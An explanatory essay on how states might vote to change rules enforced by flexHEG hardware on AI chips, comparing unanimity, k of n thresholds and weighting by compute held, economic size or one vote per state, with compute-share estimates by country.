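# Voting on changes to chip-enforced AI rules: by compute held, by economic weight, or one vote per state

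## What is put to the vote when chips enforce AI rules

Companies train and run the most capable AI systems on specialised processors called AI chips, which they install by the thousand in data centres. The processing capacity of these chips is called compute. A large training run needs many chips, and only a few firms can make them, so people trying to hold states to an agreement about AI have often started with the hardware. Inspectors or cloud companies could report on how developers use the chips, but rival governments may not trust any third party to look that closely at their AI programmes.

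*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the check into the chip's housing. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a tamper-protected processor attached to an AI chip. It can verify claims about what the chip computes and, if governments want, block computations that break the current ruleset. Governments could change the ruleset by issuing new firmware, which a device would install only if enough states had signed it. The hardware does not determine which states' signatures count, how many are needed, or whether some should weigh more than others.

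No treaty establishes such a regime, no body exists to hold the votes, and the flexHEG is a design with some early prototype work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a rough estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years for chips with the hardware built in to displace other chips in frontier AI development, counting from the day a manufacturer begins work. Retrofitting could be quicker.

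### How a chip can enforce a rule

The AI chip and its memory sit inside a sealed case, called the secure enclosure, with sensors that detect intrusion. One possible sensor is a mesh of fine conductors in the wall, whose electrical resistance changes if somebody drills through it. If the sensors detect a breach, the device wipes its secret keys. If the aim is enforcement, it also permanently disables the chip, for instance by discharging capacitors into circuits that cannot withstand the voltage.

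The guarantee processor, a small general-purpose computer, sits inside the same case, between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre. Instructions and data pass through it both ways, so it can detect what kind of job the chip is doing and stop it. Petrie and colleagues want the processor's design and code to be fully public, because no government would accept a device that might hide a rival's back door. The processor also encrypts traffic between chips, which allows thousands of devices to account jointly for one job without revealing the developer's work.

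The ruleset is part of the chip's firmware, the low-level software that it runs. A ruleset might cap the size of training runs, require safety tests at intervals during training, or confine a powerful model to approved machines. States could vote only on rules that a chip can check from the computation itself. For example, when a model searches a program for security flaws, the chip cannot detect whether the user intends to fix them or exploit them.

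It is uncertain how well the enclosure would withstand attack. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers could probably defeat the best enclosures that exist today, though they find it hard to say at what cost per device. The engineers are aiming for enforcement that works against a determined government, but nobody has yet demonstrated it.

### One rule change, from proposal to installation

Suppose ten states belong to a hypothetical chip agreement, each with one vote, and passing a change takes seven votes. The current rules stop any training run at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. One member proposes lowering that limit by a factor of ten, to 10²⁶.

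To count operations, Petrie and Aarne sketch a method in which each guarantee processor logs its own chip's operations and attaches the whole log to any data it sends. The receiving processor merges the two logs, keeping the higher figure for each source. A simple running total would count some operations twice. If one chip performs 2,000 operations, sends the result to a second that performs 1,000, and then gets the answer back, the total would be 5,000 instead of 3,000. A developer might also try to split a large run into small ones, each starting from the saved result of the last. To counter this, the devices could delay unexplained outside data for some months. Petrie and Aarne estimate that with a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, a developer would need at least thirty months to reach 10²⁷.

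The proposing state's engineers write the change as firmware. Here they may need to alter only one number in a parameter file. Petrie and Aarne suggest that such a change, within an agreed range, could need fewer votes than a rewrite of the whole system. The other governments read the code and test it. Those in favour then run the file through a hash function, which reduces it to a short fingerprint, and each signs the fingerprint with a private key that only it holds. Any later change to the file would give a different fingerprint and void the signatures, so each government approves only that exact text.

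Each device carries the matching public keys of the approvers, the states or groups of states whose signatures it recognises. When the file arrives, the device recomputes its fingerprint. It skips unknown signers and repeat signatures, checks the rest against the public keys, and installs the file once it has found seven valid signatures. This is a k of n rule, meaning that a change passes with k of the n votes that exist. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because the device counts only signatures.

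Suppose seven states sign and three do not, and one of those three has the largest data centres. Operators there could leave the old firmware in place. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose that each device must periodically receive a new licence to keep running. The licence specifies the oldest firmware version still allowed, so once that minimum rises, a device with the old version stops working. The licence can be delivered by any channel, so even data centres cut off from the internet for security would need it. If licences last three months, operators can put off the new limit for up to three months. Shorter licences would reduce this delay but create more work for everyone who runs a data centre.

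If a vote to change the rules fails, a ruleset with a limited update lifetime still lapses unless the approvers replace or renew it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes letting a fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the old ruleset.

Some months later, a company in one of the three outvoted states starts a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which the old limit allowed. The devices merge their logs as usual, and the job halts at the new limit of 10²⁶ without anyone having to persuade the company's government to cooperate.

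### A paper rule and a chip-enforced rule

If the ten states had written the limit into an ordinary treaty, the three could have kept training as usual after the vote. They would have risked protest, retaliation and some loss of cooperation later.

Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, built a theory of voting rules on this weakness. In their model, N countries vote on a joint action that works only if all of them take part. Each country gains a benefit B from it. Supporters bear a cost L, smaller than B, and opponents a cost H, larger than B. If one adds up everybody's gains and losses, the action is worth taking when the number of supporters reaches

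N × (H − B) ÷ (H − L), rounded up.

The right voting threshold depends on how much the opponents lose. With Maggi and Morelli's illustrative values (B = 1, L = 0.5, H = 1.2) and ten countries, three supporters are enough because the seven opponents lose little. If the opponents' loss rises to 2, seven supporters are needed.

If an outside authority can enforce the result, the best rule in this model is almost always a majority of some size. Without such an authority, an outvoted country complies only when it values future cooperation more than the gain from defecting now. Where governments give the future too little weight, unanimity is the best rule they will follow, because no country has to act against its own wishes.

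A chip that halts the job would be an outside enforcer of the kind international organisations usually lack. On this reasoning, flexHEGs should make majority voting workable on matters where states have so far insisted on a veto. But in Maggi and Morelli's model, countries choose the voting rule before they know which side of future disputes they will be on, and all face the same odds. States negotiating over AI would have a better idea of their side, because a cap on training runs binds the states that have the chips to train with, and those will probably be the same states next year. A state that expects to keep losing has little reason to accept a rule merely because it is best on average.

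Enforcement in hardware also makes an agreement harder to leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found exit clauses more common where members decide by majority or weighted vote than where they need unanimity. They interpret the clauses as insurance that weak states want in case policy later turns against them. A state that withdrew from a chip agreement could still own data centres full of devices that apply the agreement's rules. Petrie and colleagues consider this an advantage, since smaller states could then trust powerful states' promises more. They also concede that a state able to manufacture chips could leave gradually by making new ones without the guarantee hardware. Members with no chip industry could not do this, so the agreement would bind them more tightly than it would bind the states they most wanted to restrain.

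### Vote shares, thresholds and blocking

The invented agreement gave every state one vote and required seven out of ten votes to pass a change. The vote shares (how much of the total vote each member holds) and the approval threshold (the share of votes needed to pass a change) are separate decisions.

Votes could be weighted by the compute each state holds, which would favour the compute holders, the states with a large share of the world's AI compute on their territory or held by their companies. Votes could instead be weighted by economic size, as they are in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Or each state could have one vote, as in the UN General Assembly. Of the three rules, this would be the most favourable to the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, which often act as a group in UN bodies.

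Any of these can go with any threshold, and the combination determines who can stop a change alone. If a change needs a share T of all votes, a member can block it by itself when the others together fall short of T:

blocking share = anything above 100% − T.

If a decision needs 85% of the votes, a member with more than 15% can block it alone. A member with exactly 15% cannot, because the others can reach 85% without it. The IMF uses this threshold for its most important decisions, and only the United States has enough votes to block them alone.

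In a hypothetical case, one of the ten states has 60% of the group's compute and 25% of its economic weight. This example shows how much depends on the combination.

| Votes shared by | Its share | More than 50% needed | Two thirds needed | 85% needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute held | 60% | Passes or blocks alone | Blocks alone | Blocks alone |
| Economic weight | 25% | Cannot block alone | Cannot block alone | Blocks alone |
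| One vote per state | 10% | Cannot block alone | Cannot block alone | Cannot block alone |

At a threshold of 100%, the differences between the rows disappear because every member can block a change, however small its share. The weights matter more as the threshold falls.

The devices could apply any of these voting rules. Petrie and Aarne's sample code counts each signature as one, but they allow for more complex logic, and a device could as easily add up weights attached to the keys. They also note that an update can change who may sign the next update and how many signatures it needs, so states would also be voting on the voting rule itself.

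*Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) describes the basic trade-off in setting the threshold. A higher threshold raises decision costs, because more states have to agree, but lowers what Posner and Sykes call exploitation costs, because fewer states can be outvoted. They consider every major voting system now in use unsatisfactory in some way, and blame the difficulty of the design problem more than the selfishness of great powers.

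Chip enforcement would sharpen the trade-off. An outvoted state loses more from a bad decision if its machines stop than if it can quietly ignore the decision, so exploitation costs rise. Enforcement makes majority voting workable in Maggi and Morelli's model, but it also gives likely losers a reason to hold out for a high threshold or a large share of the votes.

### Which rules states have chosen

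Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, collected the voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. About 45% used majority voting with equal votes, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting, according to the breakdown of their data in Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). The figures cover the founding rules for ordinary decisions in each organisation's highest body. They leave out the special majorities that many organisations require for amendments or budgets, and they count a body of three neighbouring states the same as a global one.

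Formal votes are rare in some of these organisations, whose members prefer to decide by consensus. Blake and Payton argue that the voting rule still matters, because delegates know who would win a vote, and a state that would lose often sees no point in forcing one.

The choice of voting rule also varies with an organisation's purpose and size. In Blake and Payton's statistical model, being a bank or fund raises the probability of weighted voting by 76 percentage points, and being a commodity organisation, such as a producers' cartel, raises it by 30. Both kinds of body depend on a few members for money or goods, and those members can demand extra votes for joining. A focus on international security raises the probability of unanimity by 48 points. For organisations without these features, the model gives an even chance of unanimity with about five founding members, and a probability of majority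 voting above 90% with more than forty.

A chip agreement would have all of these features. It would deal with security, where states like to keep a veto. It would be of little use without the main compute holders, who could bargain for weighted votes much as creditors do in a development bank. And if many states from the Global South joined, it would have far more than forty members, most of them with few chips and good reason to ask for an equal vote.

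## The flexHEG reports: every approver signs, or k of n votes

Onni Aarne and James Petrie discuss the choice of voting rule in an appendix to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the companion to their technical report. They start with a veto for every major power and present voting as the main alternative, though they doubt that the strongest states would accept voting.

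### Every approver signs

In the basic design, a small set of approvers must all sign an update before any device will install it, so any one of them can block it. The approvers would probably be major states or blocs.

Unanimity is meant to stop one group of states from turning the rules against another. Aarne and Petrie want a new rule to pass only when all the approvers agree that the risk is real. But this lets the least worried government block a rule that all the others want. If four approvers want to stop training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the fifth sees no danger, the existing limit stays in place. Adding approvers makes this worse, because a larger group is more likely to include a government with a high tolerance for risk. Negotiations also take longer, while the technology keeps advancing.

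Each update expires after a set period, for example three months, to keep operators from staying on the old rules. A clock inside the device tracks the time. The first versions might last only a month, so that engineers could fix bugs quickly. Later ones could last longer, unless AI development sped up so much that the rules needed frequent revision.

Aarne and Petrie also considered a looser arrangement, in which operators prove which version they are running and other states retaliate against any that fall behind. But an operator could install the new version, prove it, and then go back to the old one. If the devices prevent this, a state could still delay its own update until its rivals had installed theirs, and for a while only that state would be able to break the new rules.

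Expiry is also risky because all the devices would lock if the approvers could not agree on the next update in time. To prevent this, a majority would be allowed to extend the current ruleset. With five approvers, any three could extend the rules, though changing them would require all five signatures.

This leaves most of the world without a signature. Aarne and Petrie recognise that smaller states might see little reason to join, and suggest that a bloc of them could act as a single approver. The bloc's key would have the same standing as a superpower's. Aarne and Petrie do not explain how the bloc's members would decide when to use the key. A bloc of a hundred states would need its own voting rule, and it could sign an AI rule that some of its members had voted against.

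A bloc with a collective seat could stop a change it disliked, but it could tighten the limits on leading developers only if every other approver agreed. That falls short of the equal say that Global South states claim, although no state could block a change alone if nearly two hundred members had equal votes.

### Votes in place of vetoes

The alternative is the k of n rule from the ten-state example, except that members may have different numbers of votes. Aarne and Petrie would even let companies vote, since a few multinationals might have enough leverage to bargain for a vote. A state could divide its votes among several independent representatives, but Aarne and Petrie expect governments to make their representatives vote the same way.

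They write that a state needs n − k votes to block a change by itself. The correct number is one higher. Take n = 10 and k = 7. If three votes are withheld, seven are left and the change passes. If four are withheld, only six are left and it fails. In general, a member with b votes can block when the remaining votes fall short of k:

n − b < k, so b must be at least n − k + 1.

The number of votes needed to block a change is the blocking share counted in whole votes, and the printed formula puts it one vote too low. The error would hardly matter with thousands of weighted votes, but in a small council it changes who has a veto. Suppose three members have one vote each and a change needs two. By the formula, each member could block the change alone, when in fact any two can outvote the third. If a change needs all n votes, the formula gives zero, so a state with no votes could veto it.

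The corrected number also limits how many states can have a veto by vote weight alone. If there are 100 votes and a change needs 70, a veto takes 31. At most three states can have that many, which would leave seven votes for all the others. If a change needs 85 votes, a veto takes only 16, and up to six states could have one. Negotiators who want to give several large powers a veto this way will end up raising the threshold.

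### Why major states would hold out for a veto

Aarne and Petrie expect every major state to bargain for enough votes to block. They worry about collusion because they know of no clear mechanism that would guarantee neutral rules. A coalition with k votes could pass a rule that slows down a type of chip or AI model that one country mainly uses, without naming the country. Suppose one state has built its data centres around a domestic chip while the others all buy from the same foreign supplier. The coalition could find a safety reason to restrict some feature of the domestic chip, and the state's own machines would then enforce the restriction.

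The motive might be a political quarrel, or it might be commercial or strategic, if the coalition wanted to force a leading AI developer to share its technology. The target could not ignore such a vote, so a compute holder would have reason to want the veto in writing before it installed the hardware.

But a veto also protects its holder from rules that everyone else has good reason to want. Aarne and Petrie themselves say that if one state is gaining so much power through AI that it could dominate the others, a supermajority that can restrain it may be desirable. They think states might agree to this if they were sufficiently unsure which of them would be restrained. As with Maggi and Morelli's model, a state that already has most of the chips would have little of that uncertainty.

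Vetoes could also give states more to gain from cheating. Suppose a state secretly finds a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules. The other states find out and want to loosen the rules on their own chips to keep up. If the cheating state has a veto, it can refuse to sign, and its rivals remain bound by rules that it no longer obeys. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of this could deter key states from a chip-enforced agreement. Under a k of n rule, the others could pass the change without the cheating state's signature, as long as that state had at most n − k votes.

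### When a vote fails

The rules on these devices expire, so a failed vote doesn't leave the old rules in force as it does in most organisations. What happens next depends on a default that the states chose earlier, and each possible default gives someone a different kind of leverage.

| Default when no update passes | What the devices do | Who gains leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown | Stop working | Any approver that can manage without the chips for longer than the others |
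| Baseline ruleset | Run only small or pre-approved jobs | States that do little frontier development |
| Extension by one approver | Keep the current rules if one approver signs | Any approver that prefers the current rules |
| Extension by a majority | Keep the current rules if a majority signs | Any group large enough to prevent a majority |

Lockdown gives a holdout the most power. Under unanimity, each approver can already stop a change. If the devices also lock at expiry, each approver can shut down all AI computing on them by doing nothing, and it gets a new chance to do so every three months. Aarne and Petrie expect that approvers could use this to extract excessive concessions. In the worst case, again, a state that has broken the protections on its own chips could refuse every update and let its rivals' data centres shut down while its own kept running.

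The reports also argue for accepting lockdown. AI development could affect everyone's survival, so perhaps it should continue only with the consent of all the major parties. States could accept lockdown more easily if the devices could separate research from everyday use. Research chips would stop at expiry, while chips that run finished models, especially in critical systems, would keep working under a baseline ruleset.

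Letting one approver extend the rules solves the hostage problem but makes cheating easier. All five approvers might sign a stricter update, and one of them could then secretly sign an extension of the old rules and load it in some of its own data centres. The devices there cannot detect that a newer update exists. If an extension needs a majority, a cheating approver needs partners, but the hostage problem returns. With three approvers and two signatures needed, any two can refuse to extend the rules and make demands of the third.

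The same thing happens with k of n votes. Suppose a change in the ten-state agreement needs seven votes and an extension needs six. Four states can block a change, but the old rules continue. Five states can also block the extension, and the outcome then depends on whether the devices lock or fall back.

Extensions favour whichever side likes the current rules. If a proposal would lower a training limit, the compute holders can vote it down and carry on as before. The states that want restraint have the advantage when the current limit is strict and the proposal would raise it. Aarne and Petrie note that some people would welcome the threat to withhold an extension, because it could give a group the leverage to demand more safety or a fairer share of AI's benefits. A collective approver for smaller states might want to use the threat this way, but as one approver of five, it could not do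 so alone if three signatures were enough to extend.

Secret extensions have two technical remedies. Devices could prove to outsiders which version they are running and refuse to return to an older one, though a government might claim that the devices in question had been lost in transit. Alternatively, each approver could keep its signing key inside a flexHEG device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two versions with overlapping lifetimes. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. A signature proves that a state has signed something, but they think that proving a state has not signed something would probably take evidence from every device that contains its key.

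### Making it safer to lose a vote

States might give up the veto more readily if there were a limit on how much they could lose in a vote. The baseline ruleset, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights, could provide one such limit. It could allow any job on a cluster of chips that is too small, and too poorly connected to the outside, to do anything very dangerous. It could also allow particular jobs that governments had signed as permanently safe, such as running a common scientific simulation or a certain model with its safeguards in place.

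A state that lost a vote could then reject the new rules, let its devices fall back to the baseline, and keep its everyday AI services running. Aarne and Petrie think this would make k of n voting more acceptable and might remove the need for extensions. They still doubt it would satisfy a major state, which would not want to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

Petrie and Aarne also consider a baseline very hard to build in early versions of the technology. If nobody can take the baseline away from users, nobody can force them to update it either, so any loophole in it could stay open for the life of the chip. The level is also hard to choose because, as they point out, a generous baseline would leave little to govern, while a very restrictive one would be almost the same as having none. Permanently approving a model is risky too, because people may not discover what it can do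 until long after its release. If each state could approve its own jobs as safe, it could exempt itself from the common rules, so the list of safe jobs would need a voting rule as well.

States could also agree in advance on limits to future rulesets. A device would reject any update that broke those limits, however many signatures it had. David Dalrymple (Davidad), who developed the original flexHEG concept, regards such limits as part of it. In an undated talk, *flexHEG*, he calls for updates that can irreversibly narrow the range of later policies. He also calls for a "quorum to change the quorum", so that an agreement could begin with one state or a few and add more without new hardware.

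Aarne and Petrie are less confident about rules that limit future rules. Some would be simple to check. For example, a device could refuse any update that set the training limit below 10²⁵ operations. But a state that fears being outvoted wants to know that the majority will not single it out, and that is hard to define precisely enough for a processor to check. A majority that could not lower the training limit might still slow down the state's chips through another rule. Davidad's talk does not answer this objection, because it describes what the mechanism should achieve but not how to write such a restriction.

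A ratchet, under which rules can only become looser, would be easier to build because states could leave updates voluntary. Operators would install the updates that gave them more freedom and skip the rest, so no majority could take away anything a state's chips could already do.

A ratchet is difficult because its first ruleset has to be strict enough for dangers nobody has seen yet. Aarne and Petrie can imagine governments accepting such a ruleset after a major AI incident, if the governments all agreed that the danger was real but could not tell how large it was. They might ban all computing jobs above a moderate size and then permit particular kinds of work as evidence came in. The restricted chips would go first to data centres that run approved models, and research would move onto them gradually. Even so, operators could leave security flaws unpatched, and better algorithms might eventually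 make jobs below the original limit dangerous. A majority would keep some hold over a leading state by being able to decline to approve the work that state most wanted to do.

For licences that work as an off-switch, Aarne and Petrie suggest reversing the signature rule, so that a licence from any one of several major states is enough to keep a chip running. The chip would then stop only if all of those states refused to license it.

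Petrie and colleagues describe another arrangement that needs no vote. Each state would bind its own devices to a ruleset for a fixed period, on the understanding that the others would do the same, and could not release them early. Members would also promise to renew well before the period ended, so the others would have warning if one meant to leave. No state could be outvoted, but the arrangement could include only what every member was willing to accept.

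### Whether states would stay in

Aarne and Petrie use a small game-theoretic model to ask whether states would keep to an agreement. It has two rival blocs, both already inside. Each can go on cooperating or start to cheat in secret. Once one side discovers that the other is cheating, the agreement collapses and both race to develop AI. In simplified notation:

- Cooperation is worth 1 to each bloc.
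- Winning the race is worth W.
- Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe.
- An uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe with probability d.
- If there is no catastrophe, the bloc that cheats first wins with probability p.

Cheating does not pay as long as

W × (1 − d) × p < 1.

In their example W is 1.5 and d is 10%, so p must be below 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74. A bloc would need to believe it had roughly a three-in-four chance of winning before cheating was worthwhile. The 10% draws on a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, in which the median of 2,778 machine-learning researchers gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie use a higher figure because the survey estimates include the possibility that states will cooperate, and because a race could also lead to lesser catastrophes such as a great-power war.

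The result is sensitive to W. The reports say that a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount would put W between 2 and 10. If W is 2 and the risk of catastrophe is still 10%, the cut-off falls to 0.56, not much above even odds. The risk would have to be about one in three to bring the cut-off back to 0.75.

One of their general conclusions contains an algebraic error. They write that cooperation is stable, whatever the odds of winning, if d is greater than 1 ÷ W. The inequality gives 1 − 1 ÷ W, which equals 1 ÷ W only when W is 2. When W is 4, the catastrophe risk must be above 75%, not 25%. The model therefore gives much less reason to expect cooperation than they suggest when the prize is large. The error does not affect the cut-offs of 0.74, 0.56 and 0.75, which follow from the inequality itself.

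Getting a leading state to join could be harder than keeping it in. Aarne and Petrie think a bloc with an 80% chance of winning the race might still join, given plausible values. With the values in their own example it would not, because 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 is 1.08, which is more than 1. For the bloc to join, the risk of catastrophe would have to be above about 17%.

They suggest that the bloc that is behind could offer the leader concessions to make cooperation worth more to it. These could include a veto or extra votes. Conversely, if a bloc expected to lose votes and therefore valued staying in at 0.9 instead of 1, the cut-off in the example would fall from 0.74 to 0.67. But the model cannot settle how to share out votes, because with only two players there is no majority that could outvote either of them and no third group of states that could bargain with both. It also treats defeat by a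 rival as no better than the destruction of both sides. Aarne and Petrie concede that governments would probably prefer defeat, which makes racing more tempting than it is in the model.

They also compare chip-enforced rulesets with a verification-only agreement, in which the devices prove how they have been used but block nothing. If one side cheats, the other can detect it quickly and drop the restrictions at once, so the first to cheat gains little and p stays near one half. Under an enforced ruleset, p is higher because a bloc that has secretly learned to unlock its own chips gains a lead over rivals whose chips are still restricted, and they need time to catch up.

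For this reason Aarne and Petrie think verification alone would probably be more stable, if it could deal with the underlying risks. They see two problems with it. Every member would keep a large stock of unrestricted chips, so a very fast race could start if the agreement collapsed. And if a state could do decisive damage within hours, which they did not find plausible in April 2025, the others would have no time to respond.

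A verification-only agreement would also make the vote much less binding. Petrie and Aarne observe that devices that only report do not need compulsory updates, because each report shows which version it refers to. A state that lost a vote could openly stay on the old rules, and the others would have to decide whether to retaliate, as under an ordinary treaty.

### Who holds the signing keys

The voting designs assume that each government controls its own key and that no other key will work. On existing AI chips, the manufacturer normally signs new firmware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists preventing a chip designer from abusing this authority as a challenge. A designer that kept a working key could install a ruleset that no state had voted for. The government with legal power over the company might then have more influence than its vote share would give it.

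Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a chip with thousands of small circuits, each of which stops working unless it receives a fresh licence. Petrie leaves open who would authorise the licences, but mentions domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement as options. Anyone who stole the signing key could license any chip, so Petrie suggests that several independent parties should have to cooperate to use it. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the key, the chips would stop working permanently, so there should also be backups in different places.

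In this design the matching public keys are part of the circuit. A flexHEG update can add or remove approvers, but here the list of recognised keys would stay fixed for the life of the chip. A state that joined later would have to share control of an existing key or wait for new chips, which would give the founding members a lasting advantage.

*Governable AI* (2025) would also let any M of N authorised individuals approve new rules for an AI system, and compares this to a parliamentary majority. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) treats whoever holds the licence-signing key as the governing authority, which could be a group of stakeholder representatives, a regulator or an escrow agent.

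Chandra and colleagues address single AI agents already in use and the people those agents affect. In their scheme, supporters and opponents contribute a special currency, and the number of contributors counts for more than their wealth. The scheme adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares each total. Five supporters who give 4 each score (5 × 2)² = 100, while a single opponent who gives 36 scores only 36. But the scheme excludes catastrophic and irreversible harms, which a chip agreement would largely be about. For those harms, they want a fixed safety limit that no amount of support can raise.

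Researchers have studied enforcement more than who should control it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the technical measures in eight proposed agreements but does not cover institutions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses a closely related idea, in which several parties must sign before a large training run can start. Ansari rates this idea "speculative", the lowest of four feasibility ratings, because nobody has built a prototype. Ansari also expects many states to reject a remote off-switch controlled by a few chip-producing countries, and finds that proposals to share such control among several countries exist only in outline.

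Ansari leaves open who chooses the signatories and what should happen if one does not respond. A k of n rule treats silence as a vote against, which matters more if the rules have to change quickly. Davidad wants devices that can accept a new policy as often as every ten minutes, so that governments can respond to an AI emergency. Few cabinets could meet in that time, so governments would have to delegate their signatures beforehand to officials on duty or to an automatic procedure.

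## Votes in proportion to compute held

In the ten-state example, the country with the largest data centres lost seven votes to three. If votes had been proportional to compute, it might have outvoted the other nine combined.

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, uses customs records and Chinese production figures to estimate where AI chips end up. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 was in the United States as of October 2026 and about 10% was in China, including chips made in China. That leaves about 18% for everyone else. The American share is growing. It was 78% of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research.

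Figures for the other 18% are less complete. *不足5%！欧洲AI算力全球占比悬殊，德拉吉呼吁欧洲大规模建设AI数据中心* (冯, 2026) reports that Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, puts the EU's share of world AI compute below 5%. In May 2025, Epoch AI described the roles of Germany, Japan and France as marginal. The Gulf states have large plans, including a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, cites an Oxford analysis that found data centres suited to advanced AI work in only 32 countries. India had at least five and Japan at least four, while Africa and South America had almost none. More than 150 countries had none, so they would have no votes under a strict compute weighting.

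### Whose compute it is

Customs records show which country a chip went to. An agreement could also count chips by who owns, uses or makes them. If an American cloud company builds a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, fills it with Nvidia chips and rents all of it to a French developer, the chips would add to the Emirates' votes if counted by location, the United States' if counted by owner and France's if counted by user.

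| What the agreement counts | Who gets the votes |
|---|---|
| Location | United Arab Emirates |
| Ownership | United States |
| Use | France |
| Manufacture | United States, where Nvidia designs the chips, or Taiwan, where factories package them |

Counting chips by the location of the factory would give Taiwan most of the votes, because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through its packaging plants. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it might not be a member.

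Data centres like the one in the example are fairly common. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centre fleets, and says the American ones often build abroad. It assigns rented compute to the cloud company, so by its count OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. Draghi complains that most of the data centres now under construction in Europe serve American technology giants, and that even a European operator such as Nscale sells most of its capacity to American buyers. Counting compute by owner or user instead of by location would therefore probably reduce the EU's share.

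Government-backed projects have this problem too. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026) tracks more than 170 national AI projects. Over three-fifths of them have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those projects involve an American company, so about half of all the projects have a disclosed American partner.

States would also argue for whichever measure favoured them. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) compared where companies are based with where the work takes place, across the whole AI supply chain from raw materials to finished models. Swiss companies are present in nine parts of the chain, but only one of those nine is carried out in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies are present in one part, while four are carried out in Vietnam. They warn that neither the location of a company's headquarters nor that of its factory is enough to establish that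 a government has control.

Use is the hardest of these to measure, because a cloud company can rent the same chips to a different customer every hour. It is also ambiguous, because three countries could claim the use if an American data centre runs a Chinese model for an Indian bank. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure gives Chinese models a platform to spread.

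Counting compute by location has a practical advantage for a chip-enforced agreement, because the host government can send inspectors or cut the power. Methods for checking where a chip is might also help with the count. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes growing interest in these methods among American policymakers, who want them for enforcing export controls. But a host government may have little say over what a foreign owner does with the machines, and the owner's government can often act against the company through its own courts. If the agreement counted by location, the United States would lose votes whenever an American company built abroad, even though American law would still apply to the company.

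### How much the measure changes China's share

The American share measured by ownership is at least as large as in the customs estimate. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. xAI held roughly another 3%, which brings the total to about 74% before counting smaller American owners.

China's share depends much more on the measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companies just over 5% at the end of 2025, half the country's share in the customs estimate. The two figures come from different datasets and cover different periods, and the ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips.

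A state's share also depends on the unit used to measure compute. Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by the number of 8-bit operations they can perform per second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as Nvidia's H100, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Chinese data centres rely more on weaker chips, so China's share is larger in any unit that ignores performance. The Taiwanese report gives China 18% of the world's AI chips by number. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership data but measures compute in gigawatts of power, and puts China's share at around 11%.

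| What is counted | China's share | China could block alone |
|---|---|---|
| Compute owned by Chinese companies, end of 2025 | Just over 5% | Above about 95% |
| Compute that ended up in China since 2022 | About 10% | Above about 90% |
| Power use of chips that Chinese companies own | About 11% | Above about 89% |
| Known computing clusters in China, May 2025 | 15% | Above 85% |
| Number of AI chips | About 18% | Above about 82% |

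The 15% figure is the least certain of these. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its dataset of such clusters captures only 10–20% of existing capacity. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data to compare countries, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

Any unit of compute favors some types of chip over others. Running AI agents depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips, which a count of operations doesn't include. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its compute had grown 2.6 times. A state that had bought the newest chips would prefer votes based on capacity to run agents.

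### What 72% of the votes can do

With 72% of the votes, the United States could pass a change by itself at any approval threshold up to 72% and block one by itself at any threshold above 28%. At thresholds between those two figures, including a simple majority and a two-thirds majority, no other member's vote would affect the outcome.

The United States would need partners if the threshold for a change were above 72%. At 80%, it would need another 8 points, which could come from China alone or from a little under half of the remaining votes. At 85%, the United States and China together would be 3 points short. The United States could instead outvote China with most of the other holders' votes, because everyone except China has 90% in total.

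With 10% of the votes, China could block a change alone only if the threshold were above 90%, and with 5%, only if it were above 95%. A compute-weighted rule that gives China a veto is therefore close to unanimity by weight, which Aarne and Petrie expect to slow negotiations. A threshold just above 90% would also let any other group with a tenth of the votes stop a change, and the smaller holders together have nearly twice that. But the 150 countries with no data centres could not stop a change even if they all objected.

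If companies could vote, as Aarne and Petrie allow, Google could block changes alone at any approval threshold above about 75%, because it owns about a quarter of the world's compute. China could do so only at a much higher threshold.

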